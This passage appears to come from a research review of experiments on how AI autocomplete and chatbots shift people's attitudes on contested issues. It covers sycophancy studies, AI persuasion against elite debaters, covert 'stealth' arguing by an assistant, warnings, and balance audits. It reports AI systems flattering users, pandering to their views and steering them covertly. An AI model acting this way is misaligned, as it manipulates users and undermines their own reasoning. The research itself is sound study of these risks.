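*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech. People wrote about social issues while an AI tool suggested their next words, favouring one side. They expressed attitudes closer to the position the suggestions favoured, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

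Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased writing suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. One explanation is that people partly persuade themselves when they write a biased sentence. The researchers chose the bias deliberately, so the experiments show that slanted suggestions can change opinions but don't measure how biased everyday writing tools are.

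This matters for any tool meant to raise IC by helping people write. Suppose a supporter of the congestion charge stops after a sentence, and the tool suggests "On the other hand, small shops will lose customers." If she accepts it, her text becomes more differentiated. But the suggestion also makes the objection about shops rather than night cleaners, and she may come to see the shops as the main problem. A tool that suggested only "On the other hand" would let her choose the objection, though she might not think of one.

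### Agreeing with the user

Language models often agree with users, flatter them and accept their assumptions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant may make both supporters and opponents of the charge surer of what they already think, rather than push everyone toward the same side.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 Americans. Participants briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot instructed either to affirm their views or to question them, while a control group chatted about pets. The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones had the opposite effects.

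*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the third experiment separated facts from validation by having some chatbots give facts on one side and others only agree or disagree. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

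These chatbots had instructions to flatter or challenge. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment suggests why ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than people fear. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give away and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they leaned, then either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided.

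The standard AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI much more sycophantic, people converged less, but they did not move further apart than people who had no conversation. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to push people apart.

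The content of the conversations may explain the convergence. People converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts, and even a sycophantic answer can contain something the user hadn't considered. Users may also expect flattery and discount it, which would explain why people who used AI at least weekly converged more. Convergence was unrelated to how long people chatted or how many questions the AI asked, so extra reflection does not seem to be the cause. But the AI was not trying to teach, so this is weak evidence about a well-designed Socratic assistant.

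Convergence is a form of moderation, so it could still hide a net shift toward one side. Also, most of the tasks were economic decisions rather than political disputes, and people may accept advice about a portfolio more readily than advice about abortion.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied ordinary policy discussions on a smaller scale. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini and had them discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The "objective" version judged claims on their merits, two versions were sycophantic to different degrees, and the baseline version had no special instructions about how to behave.

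| Version | Opinion changed | Moved away from neutral | Lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People changed their answers about equally often with every version, but the objective version moved them 0.36 points further toward disagreeing with the proposals than the baseline did. This may be partly because the baseline tends to agree with users, as it did with their stated views at least 71% of the time on standard tests. Participants' starting views may also matter, since questioning everyone equally would move the average against the proposals if most began in favour. The experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show which version left people closest to the views they would have reached alone.

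Participants also rated the objective version as less respectful and satisfying than the other three. Training assistants to win users' approval may therefore produce ones that rarely tell users what the other side would say. Unchallenging assistants may also affect private disputes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments, sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict.

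### How far deliberate persuasion goes

Experiments in which AI is told to persuade give a sense of how far a conversation can move people's conclusions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. In text conversations with people in the UK, the debaters moved agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

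The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was only as persuasive as the debaters were after extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People could barely tell when their partner had made inaccurate claims.

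This suggests another explanation for the pattern in Xue and colleagues' study. Complex answers may contain more claims, and those claims may be what persuades users. An assistant that answers every question about the congestion charge with a page of facts may therefore shift users' conclusions substantially, even if nobody intends it to. As a precaution, it could offer two or three considerations and wait for a reply, which gives it less opportunity to persuade.

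When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez and colleagues compared deliberate persuasion with ordinary use in their eight-week experiment on universal basic income. When the assistant argued covertly, attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A separate group used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

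The difference arises partly because many users never encountered the stealth arguments, but adjusting for this only doubles the estimate, to 0.068. The stealth arguments were also brief, typically 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so the gap might have narrowed if they had waited.

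The small effect of stealth arguing is less reassuring for an assistant designed to raise IC than for one that mainly helps with recipes and spreadsheets, because people would use it to discuss contested issues at length. Those conversations would resemble the openly persuasive one in length and focus, though not in intent. When the researchers paid people to discuss social media, the quietly favourable assistant had about five times the effect of the stealth arguing.

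Users also seem to dislike being steered. Users of the stealth assistant rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, even though it mentioned basic income in only about 3% of conversations. But the difference in perceived bias was only 0.12 standard deviations, so most users noticed little or nothing.

### Do warnings help?

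Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans before they talked to a persuasive AI. The warning was that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. It cut the change in people's attitudes by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. A warning that also named the side the AI would take worked about equally well. The general version is useful because developers may not know which way an assistant leans.

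In the autocomplete experiments, though, people's attitudes shifted with a warning just as they had without one. Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers warned people before and after, and "nothing helped". Perhaps people can discount an argument they recognise as someone else's, but find this harder with sentences they have written themselves.

Orchinik and Rand had their AI argue against each participant's view, except when that view was near the middle, so their results don't show whether a warning protects people from an assistant that agrees with them. Because people tend to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased, they might apply the warning mainly to arguments they dislike.

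Warnings may also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28%. A warning that halves an assistant's influence does not make that influence fairer. If the assistant shifted supporters by 2 points and opponents by 10, a warning might reduce these shifts to 1 and 5, but the net shift would still favour the charge.

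A specific correction can do more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that when a chatbot had promoted conspiracy theories, correcting its claims afterwards could reverse the effect. That works when the claims can be checked against facts. After a slanted conversation about how much a night cleaner's pay should count, the best available remedy is probably the other side's case, which someone also has to write.

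### Developers' principles and tests of balance

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibited an assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by emphasizing points selectively or leaving out viewpoints. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

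A developer can check a model for balance by sending it matching requests from opposite sides, such as one for an essay in favour of the congestion charge and one for an essay against it, and comparing the quality of the answers. This is a useful way to catch a model that argues one side well and the other poorly, but it doesn't measure how the answers affect the people who read them.

Balanced answers can affect users unequally, for example if one side has heard fewer of the arguments before. Answers that fail a test of balance, meanwhile, may not move people in the expected direction. Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts were full of arguments for the user's own side, yet users with opposite leanings moved closer together. The uninstructed models in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment also had political leanings, but barely moved users toward them.

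Tests of single requests also can't show how responses change over a conversation. *AI Pandering* describes an audit in which simulated users with different political outlooks talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots drifted toward the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. This audit is closer to real use than a pair of essays, but it can't show whether real people's conclusions change, because the users were simulated.

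Hewitt and colleagues suggest that developers could use their benchmark to monitor models, which would mean asking people what they think before and after a conversation. This costs more than scoring essays because developers would need to recruit people for each new model and repeat the underlying Deliberative Polls as the issues changed.
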